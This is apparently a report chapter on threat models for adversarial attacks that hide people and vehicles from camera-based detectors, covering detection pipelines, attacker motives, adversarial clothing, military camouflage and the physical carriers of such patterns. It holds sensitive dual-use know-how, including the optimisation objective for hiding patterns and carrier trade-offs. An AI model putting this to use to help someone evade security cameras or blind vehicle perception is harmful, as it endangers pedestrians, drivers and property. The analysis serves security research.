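# Threat models for attacks that hide people and vehicles from camera-based detection

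## What it means to disappear from a camera system

Camera-based detection automatically finds people, vehicles and other objects in camera images. Security systems use it to raise an alarm when somebody enters a yard or a station after hours. Cars use it to brake for pedestrians and keep clear of other traffic, whether they assist a human driver or drive themselves. Both rely on an object detector, usually a neural network, which draws labelled boxes around the objects in a single image and gives each box a confidence score.

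A hiding attack is a deliberate change to the scene or the sensor that makes a detector miss an object that is present and in view. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) traces the research behind such attacks to 2014, when a group reported that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network mislabel an image. Two years later, another group printed images of this kind and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the software. Both studies tested classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Detectors at first looked harder to fool. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that altered signs that fooled a stand-in model did not fool two common detectors. Less than a year later, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) described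 posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a real stop sign. Researchers were still designing defences against such patterns in 2026.

### One pedestrian, from image to alarm

Suppose a woman walks across a car park at night, in view of a security camera on a pole and the front camera of an approaching car. Each camera produces a few dozen images a second, and each image is an array of numbers with three colour values per pixel. She can already disappear at this stage, because darkness, glare, a dirty lens or distance may leave too little information about her in the array for any software to find her.

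The detector turns the array into a list of candidate boxes. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) represents each box as six values: four coordinates, a class label such as "person", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software discards every box with a confidence below a fixed threshold. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a defence for driving systems, sets this threshold at 0.3 and calls that a common choice. If the woman scores 0.9 in one frame and 0.25 in the next, the software drops her box from the second frame, even though the two frames may look almost alike. Another filter deletes boxes that overlap too heavily with a higher-scoring one, so that one person does not produce several boxes. In a crowd, it can also delete the box of someone standing close behind another person.

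Wu and colleagues point out that attacked objects and stray patches of background both receive low scores. Lowering the threshold therefore brings back the pedestrian but also makes the system detect objects that do not exist. The security guard then gets false alarms, and the car may brake when nothing is there.

The tracker then links detections across frames. If the detector briefly misses an object, the tracker can continue its track, up to a limit that depends on the tracker's settings. The last stage uses these tracks. In the surveillance system, a rule such as "person inside the fence after ten o'clock" sets off the alarm. In the car, a planner predicts where the woman is heading and brakes if her path crosses the car's.

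These later stages can lose a person whom the sensors have found. In the best-known example, which involved no attacker, a test vehicle with an experimental Uber driving system killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019), and the system then changed its label for her several times. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated her as a new object each time the label changed, which discarded the history it needed to predict her path. About a second before the collision, a feature called "action suppression", which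 Uber's engineers had added to prevent needless emergency manoeuvres, held back braking. The software is long out of date, and Uber changed it extensively after the crash, but the case shows that a system can detect a person and still fail to act on the detection.

The self-driving Uber SUV failed to recognize the pedestrian even though it combined camera, radar and LiDAR, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). LiDAR measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and it works in the dark because it supplies its own light. Radar measures distance with radio waves and also detects how fast an object approaches or recedes. Thermal cameras, common in night-time surveillance, form an image from the heat that bodies and engines give off.

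*AD$^2$* (2026) examines end-to-end driving systems, in which engineers optimise perception and planning together rather than as separate stages. It argues that earlier analyses failed to trace a disturbance through to the steering and brakes. For these systems, it is useful to observe what the vehicle does, because there may be no separate box or track in which an intermediate error would be visible.

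### Why a pattern can lower the score

A detector computes its score by passing the pixel values through a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, engineers adjust the numbers in that series until the network gives high scores to the people in a large set of labelled photographs. The network can learn to use any mixture of texture, edges and surroundings that goes along with the label "person", and it does not have to use the cues a human uses, such as a head, two legs and a way of walking. A pattern that disturbs this mixture, such as one printed on a shirt, can therefore lower the score while the head and legs remain visible and a human observer still sees a person.

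Whether a detector finds an object depends partly on the object's surroundings. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, observed that detectors learn the backgrounds in which an object usually appears, because the training images contain both. *DetectorGuard* (2021) cites experiments in which a patch placed some distance away from an object hid it.

An input that somebody has designed to make a model err is an adversarial example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal version for images. Let $x$ be the original image and $x'$ the altered one. Then $x'$ is adversarial if the model gets it wrong and $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures how different the two images are and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance. The allowance is there to guarantee that the correct answer has not changed. In a physical scene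 it fits badly, because printing and photography wipe out tiny differences between pixels. Research on physical attacks therefore mostly uses an adversarial patch, a visible pattern that a computer has optimised to cause the error. For the patch, Xiang and colleagues write

$$x' = x \odot r + x'' \odot (1 - r),$$

where $r$ equals 0 inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the patch the picture stays as it was. Inside, the attacker may put any content $x''$. The restriction now falls on area and place, and the pattern may be as loud as the attacker likes.

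Carlini and colleagues called the gap between people and machines on such inputs "astonishingly large", but added that people under time pressure also appear to be fooled by some of them. Researchers are still studying why the gap exists, so the account of mismatched cues above is only a working explanation.

### What counts as hiding

The 2018 stop-sign work used the terms "Disappearance Attack" and "Creation Attack" for what Zhao and colleagues called a "hiding attack" and an "appearing attack", the names that have lasted. A hiding attack produces a false negative, so a car may fail to brake. An appearing attack makes the system report an object that is not there, a false positive that may cause a car to brake on an empty road.

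Misclassification is harder to separate from disappearance. *Connecting the Dots* (2020) lists it as a separate type, alongside hiding and appearing, in which the detector draws a box in the right place but gives it the wrong label. Many evaluations nevertheless count it as a success for the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues treat a person as having evaded detection if the detector assigns any class other than human, and Wu and colleagues count a missing box, a wrong label and a badly placed box alike. The effect of a wrong label depends on how the system uses the detector's output. An alarm that responds only to the label "person" stays silent if the detector labels an intruder "dog", whereas a car should avoid a solid object whatever its label. A success rate that pools these outcomes overstates how often the object vanished, by an amount that depends on the system.

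Shifting an object's box is even further from hiding the object. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a pattern painted on a vehicle that leaves it detected but shifts its estimated position as the viewing angle changes. The car behind eventually predicts that the vehicle will cut into its path and brakes unnecessarily.

Evading face recognition is a different task again, because the attacker wants the system to detect a person but fail to identify them. The masks, make-up and LED glasses that Nguyen and colleagues list among older tricks serve mainly this purpose. A carnival mask can hide a robber's identity, but a person detector may still detect him with high confidence.

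An attacker can defeat a camera in two ways without fooling a detector. One is to blind it by spraying paint on the lens or flooding it with light, which also stops a guard from seeing anything on the screen. The other is to tamper with the data by breaking into the network and replacing the video, which requires no pattern. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), leaves such intrusions to ordinary cybersecurity in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A workable test for hiding is whether a person looking at the same unaltered camera image would still find the object. An attack with light can pass this test if the object stays recognisable in the picture.

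An attack can meet the definition without using a computed pattern. NIST reports an example from phishing detection, in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples that attackers had made with simple cropping, masking and blurring.

### The parts of a threat model

According to Carlini and colleagues, a threat model usually describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a security claim can't be tested without one, because any failure can be blamed on an attacker nobody had considered. For hiding attacks, it helps to divide capabilities into the attacker's means and the limits on those means, and to define success.

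Two cases illustrate these parts. The surveillance case below is an invented break-in, based on concerns about deployed systems raised in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026). The driving case follows the threat model of Wu and colleagues.

| Part | Intruder and security camera | Attacker and passing car |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cross a fenced yard without setting off the person alarm | Make the car's detector miss a person, vehicle or traffic sign |
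| Means | Clothing or an accessory | A visible pattern on the object, projected onto it or placed near it |
| Knowledge | No details of the detector; access to public ones | Either only the undefended detector, or the whole defence except the random values it draws while running |
| Limits | No access to cameras or video; clothing that a guard would accept; several viewpoints, perhaps a thermal camera | No access to the digital image stream; no control over every pixel |
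| Success | No alarm during the whole crossing | In a frame: no box, a wrong label or a badly placed box. On the road: the car fails to stop in time |

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker can observe from what the attacker can alter, two things that are easily confused. An engineer who has read all of a car's software, for example, may still be able to change only the appearance of a roadside object.

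Researchers describe the attacker's knowledge with terms from security testing. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its structure and internal numbers, and can calculate which changes to the picture would lower the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals. Some black-box attackers can submit images and see the model's output. Others prepare the attack on their own model and hope it also works on the target, which researchers call black-box transfer. Transfer sometimes works because, according to NIST's summary of the evidence, different models trained for the same task tend to learn similar boundaries between classes. Attacks that fall between white-box and black-box are called gray-box.

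White-box access is often unrealistic for a burglar, but defenders test against it because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a protection should hold even if the opponent knows how it works, since designs leak. Carlini and colleagues add that a defence that survives a white-box attacker should also survive a black-box one, but the reverse does not follow. White-box results therefore describe the worst case, and on their own they are poor evidence of what an ordinary intruder can do.

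The success criterion causes the most confusion when people compare studies. Wu and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of frames in which the attack works. At 30 frames a second, an attack with a 90 percent success rate still leaves about three detections every second, which may or may not be enough to trigger an alarm. Zhao and colleagues argued early on that a practical attack has to fool the detector in most frames of a video, not just a few. Dela Cruz and colleagues go further for surveillance, where a detector's lapse may have little effect if the system recovers the person's identity over time. *Physical AI* (2026) states that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and are not directly comparable across different ones.

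### Fog, boxes, number plates and flashing lights

Fog can hide a pedestrian from a detector as completely as an adversarial patch can, but it isn't an attack because nobody caused it deliberately. Cases that combine an attack with poor viewing conditions are less clear. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested an adversarially altered stop sign in severe fog and low light, and separately tested an altered sign in sun glare. Perception became unreliable in the glare, and small changes in the height of the sun had large effects. Attributing a miss to the alteration requires testing a clean sign in the same scene, because the conditions alone might have hidden the sign.

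A person who crouches behind a cardboard box is hidden only in the everyday sense. Xiang and colleagues exclude full cover, reasoning that neither a human nor a machine can detect a completely invisible object. Partial cover is a matter of degree, and *DetectorGuard* limits the patch to a size at which a human can still recognise what is behind it. A large placard carried in front of the body might or might not meet that limit.

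Covering a number plate hides which car it is, but a detector still finds the car. The vehicle is therefore not hidden, and the act belongs in the same category as evading face recognition. If the plate itself is the object in the threat model, the cover puts it out of view and the reasoning about the box applies.

Emergency lights are the hardest case. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts from 16 documented crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Most happened after dark near flashing lights or flares, according to US regulators cited by The Conversation. The researchers filmed a car with emergency lights on its roof, using cameras from seven commercial driver-assistance products, and ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. In one recording, the lights were off for 15 seconds and then flashed for 15. While the lights were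 off, the detectors' confidence that the object was a car held steady above 0.9. Once the lights flashed, it swung up and down, dipping below 0.4 for three of the four detectors. For one detector, the team selected a frame with a confidence of 0.98 with the lights off and another with 0.03 with them on. In the laboratory, a light sensor showed that the lamps flashed at the same rhythm as the detectors' scores rose and fell, which is good evidence that the flashing caused the swings.

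How often the detector would have missed the car depends on the threshold and the light unit. With one of the two units Feldman and colleagues tested, a detector still found the car in 90 percent of frames at a demanding threshold of 0.9, but with the other, a fifth of its scores fell below 0.4. In a series filmed from five metres, the same detector's lowest score fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in the dark. A score of 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.3, so the effect does not always make the car disappear. Three trackers failed to smooth out the dips in score, although that test covered only one recording and one detector.

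The researchers had no access to the detectors inside Tesla's cars and say that the actual causes of the crashes may differ from their findings. They note that investigators had already identified driver distraction as a primary cause. In a reply to the researchers, the US road safety regulator said it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights.

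The flicker from a parked police car's lights is a safety fault because nobody intends an attack. Feldman and colleagues describe a separate threat model in which someone deliberately sets up such lights to disturb passing cars. This is a hiding attack if the car ahead stays recognisable in the image but the detector stops detecting it. If glare completely obscures the car, the attacker has blinded the camera. A single flashing lamp might do each in turn. Tesla told the researchers that its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, does not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

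## Who would hide people or vehicles, and why

The attacker in a hiding attack wants the detector to miss a person or vehicle. How much effort they make depends on their resources and on what happens to them if the detector finds the target.

| Candidate | What they want | Resources | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-minded wearer | To cross a public place without software logging them | The price of a garment | Almost nothing; the camera would have detected them anyway |
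| Artist or protester | Attention to surveillance, or less of it | Time, some technical help, publicity | Embarrassment |
| Intruder | No alarm | Little money, some knowledge of the site | Arrest |
| Driver avoiding plate readers | No record of the journey | Little | A record of the journey, perhaps a fine |
| Armed force | Vehicles that enemy drones fail to recognise | Large | A lost vehicle, which the enemy might have hit anyway |
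| Vandal | Damage or spectacle | Little | Low unless caught |
| Fraudster | A staged crash and a payout | Moderate | Injury, prosecution |
| Saboteur | Damage to one car company | Moderate, perhaps inside knowledge | Prosecution, exposure of any sponsor |
| State | Disruption that looks like an accident | Large | Diplomatic exposure |
| Person targeting one victim | Harm to that victim | Little, plus knowledge of the victim's habits | A warned victim, prison |

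Real examples exist for surveillance and war, but the last five rows, on driving, are inferences from what each attacker could gain.

### Who gains from a missed detection

A simple sum shows why these people need such different success rates. Suppose an attempt works with probability $p$. Success is worth $B$ to the attacker, failure costs $L$, and preparation costs $C$. The attempt pays if

$$pB - (1-p)L - C > 0.$$

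If $B$ is positive, $p$ must therefore be greater than $(L+C)/(B+L)$. A privacy-minded wearer has an $L$ close to zero, so the threshold is roughly $C/B$, and a cheap garment can be worth wearing even if it usually fails. An intruder who would lose nine times as much from an arrest as he would gain from the burglary must succeed more than 90 percent of the time, even if preparation costs nothing. His $p$ is the chance of crossing the whole yard without an alarm, which may be far lower than the share of frames in which the detector misses him.

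That threshold applies to an intruder deciding whether to break in. If he would break in anyway, wearing a patterned jacket adds little risk unless a guard notices it.

Hiding from detection on the road endangers the person who hides. Suppose a woman crosses a car park in view of a security camera and an approaching car. If her jacket makes the security system miss her, she avoids the alarm, but if it makes the car miss her, she could be hit. Her $B$ from hiding from the car is negative, so the attempt isn't worthwhile at any value of $p$, and a more reliable pattern makes it worse for her. The same applies to a driver who hides his car from the traffic behind him. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Wear Your Way Out Of AI Surveilance* joked that self-driving cars would "take care of the problem" of people in such clothing. A pattern made for one detector may well fail on a car's, and the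 car may have other sensors, but the wearer can't check before stepping off the kerb.

A driving attack therefore makes sense only if somebody else bears the harm, or if the attacker wants to be in the crash.

Hiding someone else's vehicle meets the first condition. In the deliberate version of the flashing-light problem that Feldman and colleagues describe, the person who sets up the lights need not be in the road when a car arrives. An attacker could also leave a heavy obstacle in a lane and disguise it from detectors. The obstacle would endanger human drivers too, with or without the disguise, so disguising it is worth the trouble only to someone who wants automated cars in particular to crash. A vandal has little reason to single out automated cars, but a saboteur trying to discredit one robotaxi company has a strong reason, and so might a state that wants a run of crashes to look like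 a manufacturer's fault.

A fraudster could profit from hiding his own car by getting hit and claiming compensation. But he would be inside the car during the crash, with no control over the speed of the car behind. That car's cameras would probably also record the pattern used to hide his car, which would be evidence against him.

Someone who wants to injure a particular person is the least likely to succeed. The right car has to pass at the right moment, its other sensors and later stages of software have to fail as well, and any human driver has to be inattentive. Attackers who do not care whom they injure have an easier task because they can wait while many cars pass. On a busy road, even a success rate too low to be useful against one person can therefore be dangerous. If each passing car has an independent 1 percent chance of crashing, the chance of at least one crash among 200 cars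 is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87 percent. The true figure could be well below that, because cars with the same software will tend to fail or succeed together.

### The shirts on sale

*This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, September 2026) describes a demonstration by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert. Koebler stood in front of a camera whose software drew a green box around him labelled "PERSON". When he held up Weckert's shirt, a button-down covered in blurry green and pink shapes, the box disappeared. It came back when he took the shirt away. This is direct evidence of the effect, but a shirt held up to one camera is an easier test than one that creases as its wearer walks across a square.

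In *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) describes developing and testing a shirt pattern against YOLO, a family of openly available detectors that he says underpins much commercial video analysis. He says that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that outsiders cannot check whether government systems react the same way. He also says the shirt is not a tool for evading the police or a promise of anonymity. The shirt costs $77, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*.

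Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square and underground station in Berlin. Their software classifies passers-by's behaviour as normal or suspicious. He told Koebler that it could flag a homeless person lying on the ground and bring the police. On his own page, he objects that the city keeps the system's manufacturer secret. The shirt is partly an argument about this secrecy. He asks how far the public should trust a system that outsiders cannot test if a piece of fabric can defeat a widely used detector.

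Other designers give similar reasons. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Rachele Didero, who founded the Italian label Cap_able, began work on such clothing in 2019 as a student in New York, after noticing how many biometric cameras the city had. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, she argues that people can refuse cookies on a website but have no equivalent choice in the street. In the same article, Nicole Scheller of the label Urban Privacy says the clothes protect identity and also raise awareness, because they are so eye-catching. The textile label UNLABELED and the clothing brand NEXUSVII also present their camouflage as a way to raise awareness. It won a 2026 design award, according to D&AD's *Camouflage Against the Machines*.

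The sellers and their customers are therefore unusually tolerant of failure. Wearers can still make their statement with a garment that no longer fools any software. The designer Kate Rose told 404 Media (2026) that anti-surveillance clothing gets people talking about how the technology works. Her own line, Adversarial Fashion, prints fake number plates on fabric so that plate readers record vehicles that do not exist. This is an appearing attack, which protects the wearer only indirectly, by filling the database with false records.

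The critics mostly doubt that the effect will last. 404 Media judges most anti-surveillance wearables unreliable because algorithms and camera resolution keep improving. Its main example is CV Dazzle, a 2010 project by the technologist Adam Harvey that used face paint and hairstyling to fool one face-recognition algorithm. In 404 Media's *The State of Anti-Surveillance Design*, Harvey says he tries to point out the project's limits, but people keep painting their faces. Hackaday's writer thought Weckert's tests appeared to work, but wondered for how long and noted that the wearer "sticks out like the proverbial sore thumb".

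Some of this criticism concerns face recognition rather than person detection. CV Dazzle was meant to defeat face recognition, so its decline does not prove that patterns against person detectors will lose effectiveness at the same rate. The Week describes adversarial clothing in general as a defence against face recognition, although Weckert's shirt is meant to stop detectors from labelling the wearer a "person". The sellers' demonstrations are no better as evidence, because the sellers choose which detectors to use.

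### Privacy against security

The privacy case is strongest where a system built for one purpose is now used for another. Flock Safety, an American company, began marketing number-plate cameras to homeowners' associations in 2018. 404 Media reports that by 2025 its network had more than 80,000 cameras and roughly 6,000 customers, including cities and police departments. The outlet obtained records of more than 160,000 searches over two weeks. Local police had run thousands of searches for reasons such as "immigration", some of them on cameras in states that bar local police from enforcing immigration law. A driver who has committed no crime could reasonably want to stay out of such a database.

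The security objection is that clothing that defeats detectors would work whatever the wearer's motive. A shirt that keeps a demonstrator out of a log would also keep a burglar from setting off an alarm. The wearer may also miss out on help, because software that detects a person lying on the ground can call for assistance as well as alert the police. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects that governments might ban such clothing if it ever proved effective, according to The Week.

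The stakes for both sides depend on how well the clothing works. A shirt that fails against most cameras does little for someone who wants privacy or for a burglar. The conflict becomes serious only if a garment works against many deployed systems and looks ordinary enough for a guard to ignore, and nobody could claim that present designs do both.

### Painted trucks and tyres on bombers

Armed forces have a more pressing reason to hide from cameras. In late May 2026, photographs of Russian military trucks with white stripes or leaf-like swirls over their dark green paint began to circulate. In *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, Newdick (2026) interprets the patterns as an attempt to confuse Ukrainian drones that use machine vision to find targets. James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, called that explanation almost certain in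 *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage*, a France 24 report reprinted by Modern Ghana.

A drone moves around as a car does, but its software looks for a target to strike, so a truck's crew benefits from going undetected, just as someone under a surveillance camera does. An army can also accept a poor success rate, because the trucks are targets whether or not anyone paints them. A failed paint job leaves them little worse off, and a small reduction in risk adds up over many journeys. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, describes the tactic as part of a war of attrition, in which each side collects small advantages and makes the other spend resources on adapting.

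It is unknown whether the paint works. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that it makes trucks look unlike anything in the software's training images. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because the drones' makers can retrain the software on painted trucks, after which the painters can change the design. But Marijan warns that a drone trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a civilian vehicle with a similar logo. She also notes that the paint offers little protection if the drone relies mainly on thermal imaging. Many of these drones also still have a human operator, who would notice a striped truck more easily than a green one. Newdick concludes that the paint is useful only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, either directly or through a camera.

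Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it laid old tyres on the wings of its bombers. A US Central Command technologist later said that tyres on a plane's wings make many vision models fail to recognise it, and The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remarks as confirmation of Russia's motive. The tyres did not save aircraft in Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian air bases. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the operation, so the attack was a poor test of whether tyres confuse vision models.

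### The argument that attackers choose cheaper means

Stripes and old tyres are crude compared with a pattern optimised against a neural network. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that we should expect crude methods. A gradient here is a calculation of how each small change to the input would raise or lower the model's score, and it is the usual tool for making adversarial patches.

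Attackers care about a model's error only as a way to get a real-world outcome. An intruder, for example, wants to leave with stolen goods. If a guard sees him on the monitor, it doesn't help him that the software failed to detect him.

The second premise is that the model is one component of a larger system, and the attacker has to get past all of it. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of Facebook's spam filter, where a spammer has to get past several layers of checks, some of which use no machine learning. Similarly, a surveillance site may combine its camera with a fence, a door sensor and a guard.

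Third, attacks take money and effort, and an attacker uses the method that requires the least. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, the team found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none measured the human effort involved.

The last premise is that attackers usually have an easier route. The evidence comes from phishing, where the team found that simple, long-known tricks can still evade a working detector, as in NIST's example. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector in as few attempts as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field.

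If all four premises hold, attackers will rarely bother to compute a pattern. The first three apply readily to cameras, but the fourth needs separate evidence because a trick that works on a web page may have no physical equivalent that works on a camera.

The best-known example for cameras is a test run by the US military research agency DARPA. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* recounts it from a book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. Marines walked around in front of a person-detection system for six days to supply training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The somersaulting counts as a hiding attack because those Marines were in plain view and any human would have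 spotted them. The box does not, because it covered the Marines completely.

The story comes from a DARPA official, as retold in a book, and has no published data behind it. Scharre said that the result did not reflect what such systems could do by 2023. The story still supports the fourth premise, because the Marines needed about a day and no mathematics.

Other goals have their own simple methods. Rose recommends an ordinary face mask against face recognition, and 404 Media considers this more effective than any special clothing. A driver who wants to avoid plate readers can cover the plate, which is usually illegal but requires no knowledge of the software. Gizmodo mentions vandals who knock down surveillance cameras.

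A traffic cone is a cheap way to disable a self-driving car. In 2023, a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel stopped dozens of robotaxis by placing cones on their bonnets, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. The cars stayed where they were until someone removed the cone. Mission Local (2023) explains that the vehicles treated cones as signs of an emergency. The tactic depends on the car detecting the cone, so it is not a hiding attack. The group wanted attention and a harmless stop, and in a video quoted by Fortune (2023), it told imitators to make sure the car was empty. Protesters with those aims would have good reason not to hide something in a car's path, because the car could hit it.

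### Replies to the argument

The third premise weakens as prices fall. Weckert trained his pattern with software that academic researchers had released under an open licence, and he now sells the result for less than many people spend on a pair of shoes. Buyers don't have to compute the pattern themselves, so even if real attackers don't compute gradients, some could still wear a pattern made with them.

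Once thousands of people can buy a pattern, the companies that make detectors can buy it too and add it to their training images. Humphreys' point about truck paint also applies to shirts. How long the pattern keeps working depends on how often camera owners update their software, and a camera on a warehouse wall may go years without an update.

Adversarial patterns are easier to explain away than simpler disguises. A cardboard box moving across a yard looks suspicious to any guard, and 404 Media notes that masks can make people a target at protests. A patterned shirt is ordinary, and the wearer can say he liked the colours. This helps someone who must get past both software and people. The advantage shrinks as a design becomes famous, and Weckert's shirt had international press coverage within days. On the road, deniability would matter most to a state or a saboteur, but a pattern on a wrecked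 vehicle leaves physical evidence that a software fault would not.

*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry, partly supports the cheap-means argument. It found that researchers often assume attackers have information that is rarely available in practice. But it also found that all six of the most studied kinds of attack could apply to systems in use, so the argument does not rule any of them out. Apruzzese and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

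### Recorded incidents

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They presented this result in February 2023, so it does not cover the years when robotaxis spread and Weckert's shirt went on sale.

Lists of "real-world" attacks can overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from a collection kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had carried out the attack without malice, sometimes against products in use, and it was unclear who else would want to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper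 on detecting intrusions into computer networks, still stated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It took this claim from earlier work by Apruzzese, so it does not independently confirm it.

None of these works or the news reports on shirts, cones and trucks documents a burglary or road crash in which someone used a computed pattern to hide a person or vehicle. The confirmed attempts to make vision software miss something come from the war in Ukraine, where the benefit to the vehicles is unproven. The cones caused disruption, but not by hiding a person or vehicle.

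A lack of recorded attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened for surveillance than for driving. A successful hiding attack on a security camera raises no alarm, and an owner who later discovers a theft may blame a badly placed camera or an inattentive guard. After a serious crash, investigators examine the vehicles and the sensor data. They could still overlook an adversarial pattern if they did not know to look for one, but a long series of such attacks on roads would be hard to miss.

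## What an attacker can change in the physical world

An attacker in the physical world can wear, paint, print, place or project something, but cannot set the camera's pixels directly. If the attacker prints a pattern on a shirt, the pixels that reach the detector depend on the chosen colours, but also on the printer, the creases in the cloth, the sun, the distance and the camera's software. Most research on physical attacks tries to find patterns that still work despite all of these effects.

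### The objective behind a computed pattern

Researchers who compute hiding patterns solve versions of the same problem. Let $\delta$ be the pattern and $x$ a picture of a scene. Let $t$ be one set of viewing conditions, such as a distance, an angle and a level of light. $A(x, \delta, t)$ is the picture a camera would take with the pattern in that scene under those conditions, and $S$ is the highest score the detector gives to any box around the target. The attacker wants the pattern

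$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,S(A(x,\delta,t))\,\big] + \lambda R(\delta).$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$, for expectation, means an average over many scenes and conditions. The term $R(\delta)$ penalises patterns that could not be manufactured accurately, for example because they need colours a printer cannot reproduce. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the goal of a low score. The formula uses the highest score because one surviving box is enough for the detector to find the target.

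A small example shows why the attacker needs to minimise the average score across camera positions. Suppose a camera may see the wearer from ten equally likely positions, and the detector discards boxes that score below 0.3. Pattern A scores 0.05 from one position and 0.9 from the other nine, while pattern B scores 0.25 from all ten. An attacker who worked from a single photograph taken from the first position would pick A, and the detector would find the wearer from the other nine. An attacker who minimised the average would pick B, which averages 0.25 against A's 0.815 and hides the wearer from all ten positions.

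A low average can still mislead the attacker. Pattern C scores 0 from eight positions and 0.9 from two, for an average of 0.18. That is lower than B's average, but the detector finds C's wearer from those two positions, so an intruder who has to pass all ten would be better off with B. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study of patterned clothing under high-mounted cameras, tries to address this by also rewarding long unbroken runs of missed frames.

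The average also covers only the conditions the attacker thought to include. A pattern designed for daylight may not work under a street lamp, and designing for each additional condition means accepting a weaker effect under the others.

### Carriers and what they demand

A carrier is the physical thing that brings the attack into the camera's view. It defines much of the threat model because it determines where the attacker has to go and who might see them. In the table, only the price of Weckert's shirt is known. The other costs are rough estimates based on the equipment involved.

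| Carrier | What the attacker must touch | How close they must be | How long it lasts | Who would notice | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn pattern | Their own clothes | Close enough for the camera to resolve the print | While worn and in view | Anyone nearby, as a loud garment | $77 for Weckert's shirt |
| Patch on or around a vehicle | The vehicle, or the ground beside it | At the vehicle, but only to place the patch | Until someone removes it or weather spoils it | The owner and passers-by, though a roof is hard to see from the street | Low: large printed sheets |
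| Whole-vehicle camouflage | Almost the entire body | At the vehicle for hours or days | Until repainted | Everyone who sees the vehicle | Moderate: a paint job, plus design work |
| Projected light | Nothing on the target | In clear view of the surface | While the projector runs, mainly in dim light | People nearby, who may trace the beam | Moderate: a projector and somewhere to put it |
| Interference with the sensor | Usually nothing | Near the camera or in clear view of it | While the signal lasts | Few people on the spot; anyone watching the video may see blur or stripes | High: specialist equipment and skill |
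| Triggered pattern | A display, lamp or surface in the scene | At the site to install it, perhaps far away afterwards | Seconds or minutes, at a chosen moment | Few people before it switches on | The carrier plus a means of control |

Projected light leaves no trace once the projector is off, but it can only brighten a surface. In sunshine it adds little to the light the surface already reflects, so the pattern is faint. The attacker also has to keep the beam on the target, which is much easier with a parked car than a moving one.

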